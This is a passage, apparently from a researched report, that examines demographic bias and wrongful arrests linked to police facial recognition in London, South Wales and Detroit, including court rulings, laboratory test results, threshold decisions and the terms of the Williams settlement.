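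Those figures describe residents in 2024, and the people on a shopping street may differ from those who live nearby. But even if every crowd had the same share of Black people as Thornton Heath's, there would be only a 1.2% chance of eight or more of the ten false alerts involving Black people by chance alone. The average share was probably lower, because the force also scans large crowds in places like Oxford Circus and Victoria. Black passers-by therefore very likely faced a higher risk of a false alert than other people, although ten cases are too few to show how much higher. The test also assumes the ten alerts were independent, which would be wrong if one person had set off several of them.

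The force may have compared the ten people in false alerts with the people in all its alerts, many of whom may also be Black. That would show whether false alerts have a similar racial makeup to true ones, which is a reasonable question about the software, but it would not measure a passer-by's risk of a false alert.

South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that the force attributes demographic imbalances in its alerts to the location of the hotspots, which often overlap with deprived communities. The calculation above already allows for the effect of location on who walks past. The watchlist is a more promising explanation because, as Big Brother Watch's head of investigations argues, over-representing Black people on it would raise the risk of a false alert for Black passers-by. The log gives the size of each watchlist but not its composition, so it can't show whether Black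 people are over-represented. The software probably contributes too, because Black volunteers had more false matches at low thresholds in the laboratory test, where the watchlist was balanced between the groups.

The force could settle much of this by publishing the ethnicity of the people in the 13 false alerts from 2026, along with the ethnic make-up of its watchlists and an estimate of the same for the crowds it scans. Until it does, its statements that the system is balanced go further than the evidence. Peter Fussey, a professor who co-wrote the study of the early trials, similarly says in Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* that the laboratory's report does not support the force's claims that there is no bias.

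### Shaun Thompson's case

The force was still using the 0.6 threshold in February 2024, when its cameras matched Shaun Thompson with his brother. A court had issued a warrant for the brother, who was accused of seriously injuring Thompson and then breaking his bail conditions. Officers stopped Thompson and let him go after looking up his brother on the Police National Computer and seeing a passport photograph on Thompson's phone. South East Londoner reports that they held him for 30 minutes, although he had shown them several identity documents.

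A higher threshold might not have prevented the alert. The volunteers in the laboratory test included a pair of identical twins, whose photographs scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, well above 0.64. A pair of fraternal twins scored no higher than strangers, and brothers who are not twins could score anywhere in between. Officers therefore have to catch mistaken matches between close relatives. These officers did notice that something was wrong, but they made Thompson prove that he was not his brother when they could have started by checking their own records.

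Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, applied for judicial review in May 2024. The force had decided in March to review its policy, and it published a new one in September. In November the claimants amended their claim to challenge the new policy. In December they agreed to drop their case against the old policy, on terms that included a payment to Thompson. Holgate and Farbey do not give the amount. No court has ruled on whether the stop was lawful.

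### What the courts require

The challenge relied on an earlier case, *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, in which cameras had scanned a man who was not on the watchlist and whom police did not stop. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's use of the system was unlawful because its rules left individual officers too much discretion. The rules allowed the watchlist to include "other persons where intelligence is required" and set no criteria for where to put the cameras. The court also found that the force had prepared an inadequate data protection assessment and had breached its equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

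The claimant in the Bridges case lost his argument that the scanning was disproportionate. The court considered the effect on him negligible, and held that scanning many other people in the same way did not give that effect more weight. This makes it hard for an ordinary passer-by to argue that scanning large crowds is disproportionate. However, the court treated the automatic deletion of unmatched faces as crucial, so a force that kept them would be in a much weaker position.

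After Bridges, a force needs written rules on who can go on a watchlist and where it can deploy cameras. It also has to assess the effect on personal data and check for itself whether the software is biased, for example with a test like Mansfield's.

Thompson and Carlo argued that the Metropolitan Police's new rules still left officers too much freedom. They accepted that the force had the legal power to use the cameras, and did not argue that using them was disproportionate. In their view, the definition of a hotspot let police choose virtually any busy part of London. They offered calculations by Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, about the areas the rules covered.

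On 21 April 2026 the High Court dismissed the claim, for reasons set out in its *Press Summary* (2026). The policy limits why, where and against whom police can use the cameras, and a deployment has to satisfy all of these limits. The judges held that the number of people on a street is not a criterion for choosing a hotspot, and that some quiet places qualify while many busy ones do not. The policy also allows police to identify hotspots from "operational experience", which the claimants thought too vague. The court read this as the force's collective expertise, used alongside crime data, and not as one officer's hunch. It refused to admit Utley's reports because they dealt with the policy's reach rather than its lawfulness.

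The claimants had a point that the rules allow wide coverage. A hexagon can qualify if either its crime rate or the increase in that rate is in the top quarter. If the two groups did not overlap, half of an area's hexagons would qualify, and police may also use access routes within about 300 metres of a hotspot. But the legal test was whether the rules prevent arbitrary decisions, and rules that allow wide coverage can still set out what officers must show. To challenge whether the police need so much coverage, the claimants would have had to argue proportionality, which they chose not to do.

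Other forces can see from the 2026 judgment what kind of policy the courts will accept. The policy should name the permitted purposes, the categories of people on the watchlist and the types of location, and require an authorising officer to weigh the intrusion before each deployment. Neither judgment sets a maximum error rate or a minimum threshold. In the Bridges case, the lower court said in 2019 that the legal framework need not specify the sensitivity settings. The police can therefore change the threshold of 0.64, which has done much to reduce false alerts in London.

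Local councils have had even less influence than the courts. Newham's council voted unanimously in 2023 to suspend the cameras until there were better safeguards, and South East Londoner reports that the police and the Home Office ignored the vote. Islington's council asked for a suspension in 2024, and there were no deployments in the borough in 2025, but the log lists one there, at Angel, by April 2026.

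Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow framing of the challenge left significant questions unanswered. The claimants brought no case under the equality duty, so the court did not have to examine the force's evidence on bias in the way the Court of Appeal had in Bridges. The judges also declined to consider permanent cameras, such as those in Croydon, because they thought this would mean speculating about the future. The force still uses the Croydon cameras, and Police Professional's *MPS plans static LFR rollout in the West End* reports that the force intends to install more on street furniture in central London.

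## Demographic differences in the British police database search

In a laboratory test, the facial recognition software that British police use to search the Police National Database (PND) falsely matched Asian and Black people far more often than white people at some settings. Forces run about 25,000 of these retrospective searches a month. They have used them for longer than live facial recognition, which attracts most of the argument about bias in Britain.

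### Why error rates differ between groups

Developers train face recognition software on large collections of photographs, and it becomes best at telling apart the kinds of faces that appear most often in them. If a collection contains few Black women, the software learns less about how their faces differ and tends to give two different Black women a higher similarity score than two different white men. Cameras can add to the problem, because automatic exposure often leaves dark skin with too little detail and strong light can wash out pale skin.

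Police then apply one threshold, *T*, to everyone. If $F_g$ is the cumulative distribution of scores between strangers in group *g*, the chance that a pair of strangers scores above *T* is $1 - F_g(T)$. Because *T* lies far in the tail, a small shift in scores changes this chance a great deal.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that similarity scores follow a bell curve and that pairs of strangers in group B score half a standard deviation higher on average than pairs of strangers in group A. At a threshold three standard deviations above group A's average, one pair in 741 from group A produces a false match, against one in 161 from group B, which is 4.6 times the rate. At four standard deviations, the rates are one in about 31,600 and one in 4,300, a ratio of 7.3. The stricter threshold removes nearly all the errors but widens the ratio between the groups, so a large ratio is a poor guide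 to how many people the errors affect.

In 2019, NIST, the US standards institute, tested 189 algorithms for demographic differences, using about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*). False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than three. Women had more false positives than men. In US police photographs, American Indians had the highest false positive rates, and African American and Asian people also had raised rates.

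Some algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data is one cause. A few of the search algorithms showed no measurable demographic gap, so a buyer could test for a gap and avoid algorithms that have one. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, upgraded the Police National Database's search software two years after this study.

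### The laboratory test

The software comes from the German company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory tested it on still pictures of the 401 volunteers from its work on live cameras. The pictures were custody-style portraits, smartphone and digital camera photographs, and selfies. The laboratory searched for the volunteers in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, balanced across six groups by race and sex, as in the 2023 test. The database also held a portrait of the volunteer in 3,513 searches, but not in 3,914 others.

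| Threshold | Volunteers in the database whom the software found | Absent volunteers falsely matched | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

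Newspapers and campaigners usually quote the figures in the row for 0.80. As in the invented example, the ratio grows as errors become rarer. The error rate for Black volunteers was about four times the rate for white volunteers at 0.70, ten times at 0.75 and more than 100 times at 0.80.

The false match rate of 0.04% for white volunteers has a standard error that is also 0.04%, as happens when one volunteer accounts for all the false matches in a group. Ratios that depend on this rate, or on the similar one for white women, could easily have been much lower or higher. The demographic gap itself is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

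The rates also varied within each racial group. At the 0.80 setting, Black men had a rate of 0.4%, far below that of Black women, while Asian men had a rate of 5.3%. Volunteers aged 21 to 29 had a rate of 5.2%, against 0.1% for those aged 42 and over. At the strict setting of 0.90, the software missed some groups more than others, finding 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones.

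These rates are hard to apply directly to police work. The PND is roughly 100 times the size of the test database, so the overall rate of 0.2% at 0.85 could become something like 20%. Even at 0.90, where the test rate was zero, the true rate on the test database could still be nearly 0.1%, which could mean several per cent on the PND.

But the PND also holds a different mix of people from the test database. In the police figures the laboratory used, white men made up 69% of arrests among the six groups, and Black women 1%. A real search for a white man therefore compares his picture with many more similar faces than the test did, which should narrow the gap between groups. Police could measure the true rates by running the volunteers' pictures against the PND itself.

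The laboratory also estimated who would be wrongly ranked first if the people in the pictures had the same demographic profile as the people police arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would be 27% of the false top candidates, although they made up 7% of arrests, and white men would be 29%. The estimate still used the balanced test database, so it too probably overstates the gap.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) acknowledges that, at the setting police use, the software is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results "in a limited set of circumstances". It also says that at this setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if their photograph is in the database. In the laboratory's table, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the gap between groups was large. If police use a threshold in that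 range, the "limited set of circumstances" includes any search for an Asian person or a Black woman who is not in the database.

### A higher threshold for one month

Officials had signs of uneven performance long before the public did. Home Office tests in 2022 found that the upgraded software returned seven times as many correct matches as the old version, but it also produced more false positives for women and uneven results across racial groups. The Home Office commissioned the laboratory's test in the winter of 2023.

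According to Wilding and Boffey, police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. According to its documents, the change significantly reduced the bias but had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that they were getting fewer investigative leads, and the order was overturned the following month.

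The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from 14,000 to 3,500. Forces counted this as a loss of leads, but the figures do not separate correct leads from wrong ones, which are of no use.

The share of searches that return a potential match is $p\,t + (1-p)\,u$, where *p* is the share of searches in which the culprit is in the database, *t* is the share of those culprits the software finds, and *u* is the share of other searches that return somebody anyway. If police pictures were as good as the laboratory's, *t* would be close to 1 and *u* close to 0 at the higher threshold, so *p* would be about 14%, the share of searches that returned a potential match. For that share to reach 56% at the lower threshold, *u* would have to be about 49%. In that case, raising the threshold would have removed about 10,500 false leads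 a month and almost no true ones.

However, police pictures are often much worse than the laboratory's, and a poor picture of the right person can score below a strict threshold, so some of the lost leads were probably genuine. To find out how many, forces would have had to record which potential matches led to a correct identification at each threshold. The argument for lowering the threshold again depended on that number, which the published accounts do not include.

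The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, learned of the bias about 14 months after police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office sooner, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Home Office published the test on 4 December 2025, but its summary did not mention that the threshold change had been reversed. Wilding and Boffey disclosed the reversal about a week later. The Home Office and the NPCC refused to reveal the current threshold setting.

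The Home Office replied that it had bought a better algorithm and that police had reissued their guidance and training. It also cited human review, in which a trained operator and an investigating officer must both look at every potential match. The laboratory tested only the software, so its results do not show whether reviewers remove the bias. Reviewers may find this hard because the software selects people who resemble the suspect.

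### Pictures from real investigations

The Home Office's figure of over 99% comes from sharp pictures with the face clearly visible. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, a 2025 study by Maria Cuellar and colleagues, examined the effect of poorer image quality. The researchers degraded computer-generated faces by varying contrast, brightness, motion blur, head angle and resolution, then searched for them with openly available recognition software.

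Missed matches increased as picture quality fell, especially with blur and low resolution. False positives were highest when the pictures were close to original quality. Both results make sense if a blurred face scores lower against everybody, including the right person. Women and Black people had higher error rates throughout, and Black women had the highest.

The study did not test police software, and another algorithm assigned the race and sex of the artificial faces, so its exact rates may not carry over to the PND. The researchers conclude that face recognition remains more accurate than many traditional forensic methods even with poor pictures. That comparison favours face recognition, because a forensic examiner usually compares evidence with one suspect whom police found in some other way, rather than with millions of strangers.

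A strict threshold would leave many police searches with an empty list, while a looser one would fill the list with people who have weak scores. At least one force, Staffordshire Police, has said that it searched with composite images, a modern form of the police sketch (Wilding, 2026, *The rise of facial recognition policing*). An academic who helped to develop the composite system told Wilding that recognition rates were "very poor".

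Poor photographs in the database also limit matches. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that Scotland's biometrics commissioner and police inspectorate found many custody images from 2019 to 2024 unusable for matching. The 2% is far below the 56% of British searches that returned a potential match, but the two figures may not measure the same thing.

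### Thirteen hours in South Wales

A member of the public in South Wales reported a stalker and gave police a picture of him. An officer ran it through the force's facial recognition system, which ranked a Black man 32nd among its suggestions. *Mirren settles unlawful arrest claim against the Chief Constable*, published by the man's barrister's chambers, One Pump Court, gives his score as 37.3%, below a "reasonable" level of 70%. The operator still named him as a possible match.

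Officers handcuffed him at his home, searched the house and his car, and copied data from his devices. They also ran immigration checks on him, although he is British. After about 13 hours, his solicitor asked to see the picture and saw at once that it showed someone else, and the police agreed.

Any threshold near 70% would have kept him off the list. The software had given him a low score and ranked 31 people above him, and the operator overrode both the score and the ranking, so the failure was mostly human error. He claimed damages for false imprisonment, assault and the searches, plus an additional sum for the racial element of the arrest and the force's breach of its own policy. South Wales Police accepted his offer to settle in late November 2025 and apologised. The settlement amount is not public.

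### Alvi Choudhury

On 8 January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer of South Asian heritage, at his home in Southampton. They suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away, where he had never been. Thames Valley Police had searched the PND with a CCTV picture and asked Hampshire's police to arrest him. Wilding and Booth's *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton that day, but officers held him in custody for nearly ten hours and released him at 2am.

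Choudhury says that the suspect looked about 18, was clean-shaven and had lighter skin, and that officers laughed when he asked whether the picture resembled him. The Thames Valley officers who came to interview him told him they knew from the pictures that he was not the suspect. He was freed because officers compared two photographs, which the investigators could have done properly before asking another force to arrest him.

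Alvi Choudhury's solicitor lists other warning signs in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026). Choudhury had no convictions, he lived far from the crime, and his custody photograph was more than four years old. Distance alone proves little, because burglars may travel, but together these facts gave police reason to ask him for an alibi before arresting him.

Thames Valley Police apologised to Choudhury for his distress but denied that his arrest was unlawful or involved racial profiling, arguing that it rested on the officers' own visual assessment. Yet the force told him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". Error rates for Asian men cannot show whether bias caused this match, and the force has not published its score. In the force's reply to Choudhury, an officer saw no need to raise the case as part of wider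 learning because reviews were already under way elsewhere.

Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software* lists the grounds for his damages claim as false imprisonment and breaches of data protection law, equality law and the right to private life. By spring 2026 the apology was the only remedy he had received.

Choudhury was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. They released him without charge but kept his photograph. A judge ruled in 2012 that police were unlawfully keeping photographs of people they released without charge, and in 2021 the biometrics commissioner, Fraser Sampson, found that forces still kept most custody images indefinitely. After the burglary arrest, police took another photograph of Choudhury, and he fears it will lead to more false matches.

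Gould (2026), in *Big Brother Can't Watch What He Can't See*, advises people whom police wrongly arrested to apply to have their pictures deleted. Deletion would protect them better than any change to the software, because a search cannot return a picture that is not in the database. But they have to request it themselves, whereas a 2012 law strictly regulates how long police may keep DNA and fingerprints.

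As of November 2025, no force had told the NPCC of a wrongful arrest resulting from a PND search. That was weak reassurance, since Choudhury learned of the face search only after he complained. Two solicitors told Wilding that they were working on other claims of wrongful arrest.

### Inspectors and regulators

In 2025 the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025). The inspectorate wanted every force to search its images against the Police National Database before closing an investigation. Forces ran more than 250,000 searches in 2024, up from 85,000 in 2022 and 3,360 in 2014. Such a rule would add searches for people who may not be in the database, and so would add false matches.

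The Home Office then asked HMICFRS, the inspectorate that had told forces to expand the practice, to examine how police use the biased software. The Home Office expected the inspection, supported by the Forensic Science Regulator, to start by the end of March 2026.

The ICO has audited five forces. It made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that compliance with data protection law was lower for retrospective searches than for live cameras. This is consistent with their history, since campaigners have challenged the use of live cameras in court twice, while database searches have grown with much less scrutiny.

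### The replacement software and the planned law

The replacement algorithm, from the French company Idemia, made no errors in the laboratory across a range of thresholds. The Home Office expected it to enter use in 2026, but now says forces can start to adopt it in 2027. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), which the ministry published on 4 November, gives the new date and calls the algorithm "without bias".

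That description goes too far. The laboratory found no gap between groups at settings that produced no false matches, in a database a hundredth the size of the PND. Its results do not show that the software is unbiased at a looser setting, and in 2024 police forces successfully argued for a looser setting on the software they were using then.

In the same announcement, the government proposed a law that would create an independent watchdog for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies. The watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules from using them. Police technologies would need independent testing for bias by age, sex and race, and a statutory code of practice would set standards for every force. Police could use facial recognition only where they believed wanted people might be present, a condition that suits street cameras but is hard to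 apply to a database search.

Ministers promised in the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) to respond within 12 weeks, but their response came almost nine months after the consultation closed. William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed it on 17 November. His *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) also asks which safeguards the law itself would contain, how national standards would emerge and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules, before Parliament.

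In 2024, police chiefs already had the test results and forces still got the looser threshold back, so a duty to test software would not have prevented that episode. The code of practice could prevent a repeat if it bound forces to the settings that passed the test and required them to publish any change. The November announcement mentions neither measure, nor any duty to tell arrested people that a face search led police to them.

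## Detroit's wrongful arrests and the 2024 settlement

Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man whom they jailed for a theft he did not commit, as well as Michael Oliver in 2019 and Porcha Woodruff in 2023. In each case, police ran a retrospective face search and then included the person it suggested in a photo line-up before making the arrest. When Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024, it accepted a form of duty to tell arrested people that a face search had led police to them. The British government has not proposed any such duty.

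### Five watches

Most of the public detail about Williams's case comes from the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union and the University of Michigan wrote on his behalf. No court tested its allegations, because the city settled without admitting liability. But James Craig, the police chief at the time, told the civilian Board of Police Commissioners that the detective had done "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work".

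On 2 October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. He was inside for two minutes. The security cameras filmed him from above and at a distance, mostly from behind, and the brim of his baseball cap shaded his face. A salesperson spoke to him face to face for about 25 seconds in good light.

Police made no progress for five months. In March 2019 a detective asked for a face search using a still from the video, and the Michigan State Police sent back a report naming Williams. The search had matched the still to the photograph on his expired driving licence. The state also held his current licence photograph, but the search had not returned it as a likely match. This was a reason for doubt, since both photographs of the right person would more often resemble the still, but the still was so poor that the missing match proved little. The report included no similarity score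 or other candidates, and the detectives did not ask for them.

Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May. He tried to show photographs to staff who had been in the shop, but the company did not want to force its employees to appear in court. On 30 July he instead showed a line-up of Williams's current licence photograph and five others to a loss-prevention contractor who had only watched the video. According to the complaint, another detective had told her that facial recognition had found a match, Bussa stood a few feet away, and she compared the six faces with a still she had brought. She picked Williams. Because she had not seen the thief in person, she was repeating the software's comparison from the same bad footage.

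Bussa wrote his warrant request the same day. He stated that facial recognition "came back with a hit" and that the contractor had identified Williams. He did not mention that she had never seen the thief, that the still was blurred or that the matching licence had expired. A sergeant who worked in timekeeping approved the request because nobody from Bussa's own chain of command was in the office. A prosecutor and a magistrate approved it in August, and Bussa had not sent either of them the video. All three could judge the request only on what Bussa had chosen to include.

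On 9 January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters. They held him for about 30 hours in an overcrowded cell, where he slept on bare concrete, and released him with the charge still pending. Nobody had checked where he was at the time of the theft, when he was driving home from work outside Detroit.

By then the department's rules would have forbidden the search. A policy from September 2019 limited facial recognition to violent crimes and home invasions, but nobody reviewed warrants officers had already obtained by the old methods.

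### Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff

Detroit police arrested Oliver, a 27-year-old Black man, on his way to work the day after the line-up in Williams's case. Bussa was the detective in both cases. A thief had snatched a phone while it was recording, and Bussa submitted a distorted still from the footage that did not clearly show the thief's face, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*. Oliver spent more than two days in jail. The ACLU cites the tattoos covering both his arms as a visible difference from the suspect.

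He sued in September 2020 but did not get an order for the search's scores and candidate list until October 2022. The city argued in a motion that the witness's identification had given police probable cause, but it withdrew the motion in March 2024 and paid him $110,000.

Woodruff's case arose after the department had introduced a policy and a system of checks. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) sets out the facts. In January 2023 a man reported a carjacking and told police that he had spent hours beforehand with a woman who seemed to be involved. An analyst searched with a low-resolution screenshot of her from a petrol station camera, in which a hat hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline. The software returned 73 candidates, from which the analyst chose Woodruff. A second analyst reviewed the choice,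 and a manager confirmed it. The next day the victim picked Woodruff from a line-up that used her police photograph from 2015.

Police already had a more promising lead. The day before the line-up, the victim said the woman's name was Trinidad. A man police had caught driving the stolen car recognised her picture, also called her Trinidad, and said they were Facebook friends.

Woodruff was eight months pregnant when officers arrested her on 16 February. The officer in charge of the case saw at once that she was not the woman in the video. The officer said that a superior told her to keep the questioning short and establish Woodruff's alibi. She also said that she could not disregard a valid warrant and that the decision to keep Woodruff in custody was beyond her authority. She could not reach a prosecutor, and the magistrate told her that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant.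 Woodruff left about ten hours after her arrest and went to hospital with contractions. Two days later the same officer applied for a warrant to search Woodruff's phone records, swearing that there was probable cause and not mentioning the pregnancy. Prosecutors dropped the charges in March, saying that the victim had not come to court, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

The officer in Detroit was certain she had the wrong woman, but that was not enough to undo a signed warrant, whereas an officer in London who doubts a match can release the person on the street.

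Judge Judith Levy dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit in August 2025. The city had left the case by agreement the previous November, so the officer was the only remaining defendant. A magistrate-approved warrant normally defeats a false arrest claim, so Woodruff had to show that the officer had made false statements or left out important facts, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. Levy found no sign that the officer knew about the pregnancy or the age of the photograph. The officer had seen a record of a tattoo on Woodruff's upper right arm, and the suspect had no visible tattoo, but Levy considered leaving this out negligent at most.

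Woodruff also argued that the officer would have cleared her by making the fifteen-minute drive to her house. Levy held that the officer had no duty to investigate further when she knew of no evidence of innocence. An officer who never looks for contrary evidence is therefore unlikely to have any to leave out.

*Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) argued that the face search had tainted the line-up, and that police therefore lacked probable cause. Woodruff's lawyer chose not to adopt the argument, so Levy could not rule on it, although she called the brief's points about the technology's limits compelling.

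### How a search contaminates a line-up

A witness who picks the suspect from a line-up after a face search may only be confirming the resemblance that put that person there. James White, who succeeded Craig as chief, compared such a line-up to one that includes the suspect's twin, Government Technology reported. A witness who does not know the culprit well would pick the twin.

The effect can be put in numbers. If *G* means that the suspect is guilty and *I* that the suspect is innocent, a witness's pick changes the odds of guilt as follows:

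$$\frac{P(G \mid \text{pick})}{P(I \mid \text{pick})} = \frac{P(G)}{P(I)} \times \frac{P(\text{pick} \mid G)}{P(\text{pick} \mid I)}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that witnesses pick the culprit 60% of the time when he is in the line-up, and pick somebody 60% of the time when he is not. In a fair line-up of six, an innocent suspect receives a sixth of those mistaken picks, so he is chosen 10% of the time. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by 60/10, or six. If the suspect is there because software found the closest lookalike among millions of people, he might receive five-sixths of the mistaken picks and be chosen 50% of the time. A pick then multiplies the odds by only 1.2. If the chance of guilt was 25% beforehand, a pick would raise it to 67% in the fair line-up but only to 29% in the other, even though the detective sees a witness choose the suspect in both cases.

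The man who picked Woodruff had spent hours with the real suspect, so he should have remembered the culprit well and been harder to mislead.

Using a different photograph of the suspect in the line-up does not solve the problem, because the person and the resemblance to the culprit are the same. This happened in both Williams's and Woodruff's cases, where the line-up picture was not the one that the search had returned. Keeping the suspect's identity from the officer who runs the line-up removes the risk of hints, but it does not make the other five faces look more like the culprit's. The remedy is to find separate evidence against the person before holding a line-up.

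### "Investigative lead only"

The report that named Williams stated in capital letters that it was not a positive identification or probable cause to arrest, and that further investigation was necessary. The words "INVESTIGATIVE LEAD ONLY" were in red. The department's 2019 policy, which was in force when police arrested Woodruff, contained a similar warning.

Wessler argues that such warnings fail even when officers follow them, because a line-up counts as the further investigation they call for. A detective can obey the warning and still arrest the lookalike. The ACLU of Maryland therefore wants policies to state that a line-up after a face search is not independent evidence. This is a better instruction because it rules out the step that went wrong in all three Detroit cases.

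The known cases include only those in which a warning failed. Nobody counts the detectives who read a warning and dropped a weak lead, so the known cases do not show that warnings are useless.

BridgeDetroit reports that White blamed Woodruff's arrest on embarrassingly poor police work. In Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*, he says the software did what it was designed to do. He also found that the lead investigator had broken several policies, according to WXYZ's *DPD pushes to enact changes to photo lineups after facial recognition lawsuit*. His assistant chief said the department had reviewed all its facial recognition arrests from the previous 18 months and that Woodruff's was the exception.

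White was right that a search is supposed to return similar faces. But two lead investigators, more than three years apart, went from a face search to a line-up to a warrant with their supervisors' approval, which suggests that the procedure was faulty as well as the officers careless. White also went beyond discipline by changing the procedure, and he conceded that going straight from a search to a line-up could taint the line-up.

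### The terms

The agreement with Williams appears in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). The public copy blacks out the payment, but MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit* reports that the city council had approved $300,000 in May. Williams received nearly three times as much as Oliver, who spent longer in jail. The agreement also imposed new rules on investigations:

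- Police may not make an arrest or request a warrant on the strength of a face match alone, or of a match and a line-up together. They need additional independent and reliable evidence.
- Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must make sure that such evidence links the suspect to the crime. A face match does not count.
- Only someone who saw the culprit in person may act as a witness, and officers may not tell the witness that they used facial recognition.
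- Investigators must attach the search report to any warrant request. It has to describe flaws in the probe image and state how many other photographs of the suspect the database holds, with their dates.
- If prosecutors bring charges, they must receive the search forms. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) notes that defence lawyers may then be able to obtain them.

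These rules closely address the failures in the three cases. The contractor could not have taken part in Williams's line-up, and the prosecutor would have known that the database held a newer photograph of him. Police could not have put Woodruff in a line-up without evidence besides the search connecting her to the carjacking. The agreement's weak point is that it does not define "independent reliable evidence". If a detective offers weak evidence, such as an address near the crime, it is up to senior officers to reject it.

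Detectives must also learn how the software works, that studies have found it less accurate for people with darker skin, and what makes a probe image unreliable. The complaint alleges that Bussa had received no training as a detective.

### What came before the settlement

Many of the safeguards were already in place when the parties signed.

| Safeguard | When it appeared |
|---|---|
| Searches only for violent crimes and home invasions, with a second reviewer | 2019 |
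| No pictures from a face search in line-ups | August 2023 |
| Written approval from two commanders before an arrest or warrant request | August 2023 |
| Report form that lists a suspect's other photographs | December 2023 |
| Photographs one at a time, shown by an officer who does not know the suspect | by March 2024 |
| Independent evidence before a line-up | announced August 2023, approved May 2024 |
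| Audit, four years of court enforcement and a ban on weakening the rules | June 2024 |

The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2023) contains the August 2023 approval rule, and a presentation by the Detroit Police Department (2024) describes the new line-up method. These changes came after Woodruff sued, so although she lost in court, her case helped change the rules before Williams's settlement did.

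Williams's lawsuit probably influenced the earlier changes too. He sued in 2021, and Acker and O'Hara (2023), in *Williams v. City of Detroit*, mention several months of negotiations before the settlement. The police department says that it developed its current policy with the ACLU. The settlement itself clearly added enforcement. Until June 2028 the department cannot weaken the new protections, and Williams's lawyers can go back to the judge if it breaks them, a power that an ordinary police policy doesn't give outsiders.

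### Searches since the settlement

The counts for the last three years in the table come from two Detroit Police Department sources, *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025) and *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025). The 2020 figures come from BridgeDetroit.

| Year | Searches | Possible matches | Share of searches | Searches for a Black person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | about 69 | 60% | 111 |
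| 2023 | 102 | 40 | 39% | 97 |
| 2024 | 27 | 15 | 56% | 25 |
| 2025, to 28 December | 9 | 1 | 11% | 9 |

A possible match means that analysts found a candidate to pass to the detective, so the match rate does not measure accuracy. Craig once estimated that the software would misidentify people 96% of the time if police used it by itself. That was a guess, but if it was close, most of the possible matches in 2020 were wrong unless analysts often found the right face lower down the list. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how often facial recognition has led to an arrest or conviction, so nobody can calculate the true error rate.

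Searches began to fall before the settlement. The department attributes the fall to policy changes it made under the settlement in August 2024, but even if all 27 searches in 2024 took place before the settlement at the end of June, the rate would be about 54 a year, roughly half the 2023 figure. The rules from 2023 and early 2024, or the publicity around Woodruff's arrest, are more likely causes of that first drop. The settlement is a more plausible explanation for the further fall to nine in 2025, although the totals don't distinguish its effect from that of the directives the board had approved a month before it.

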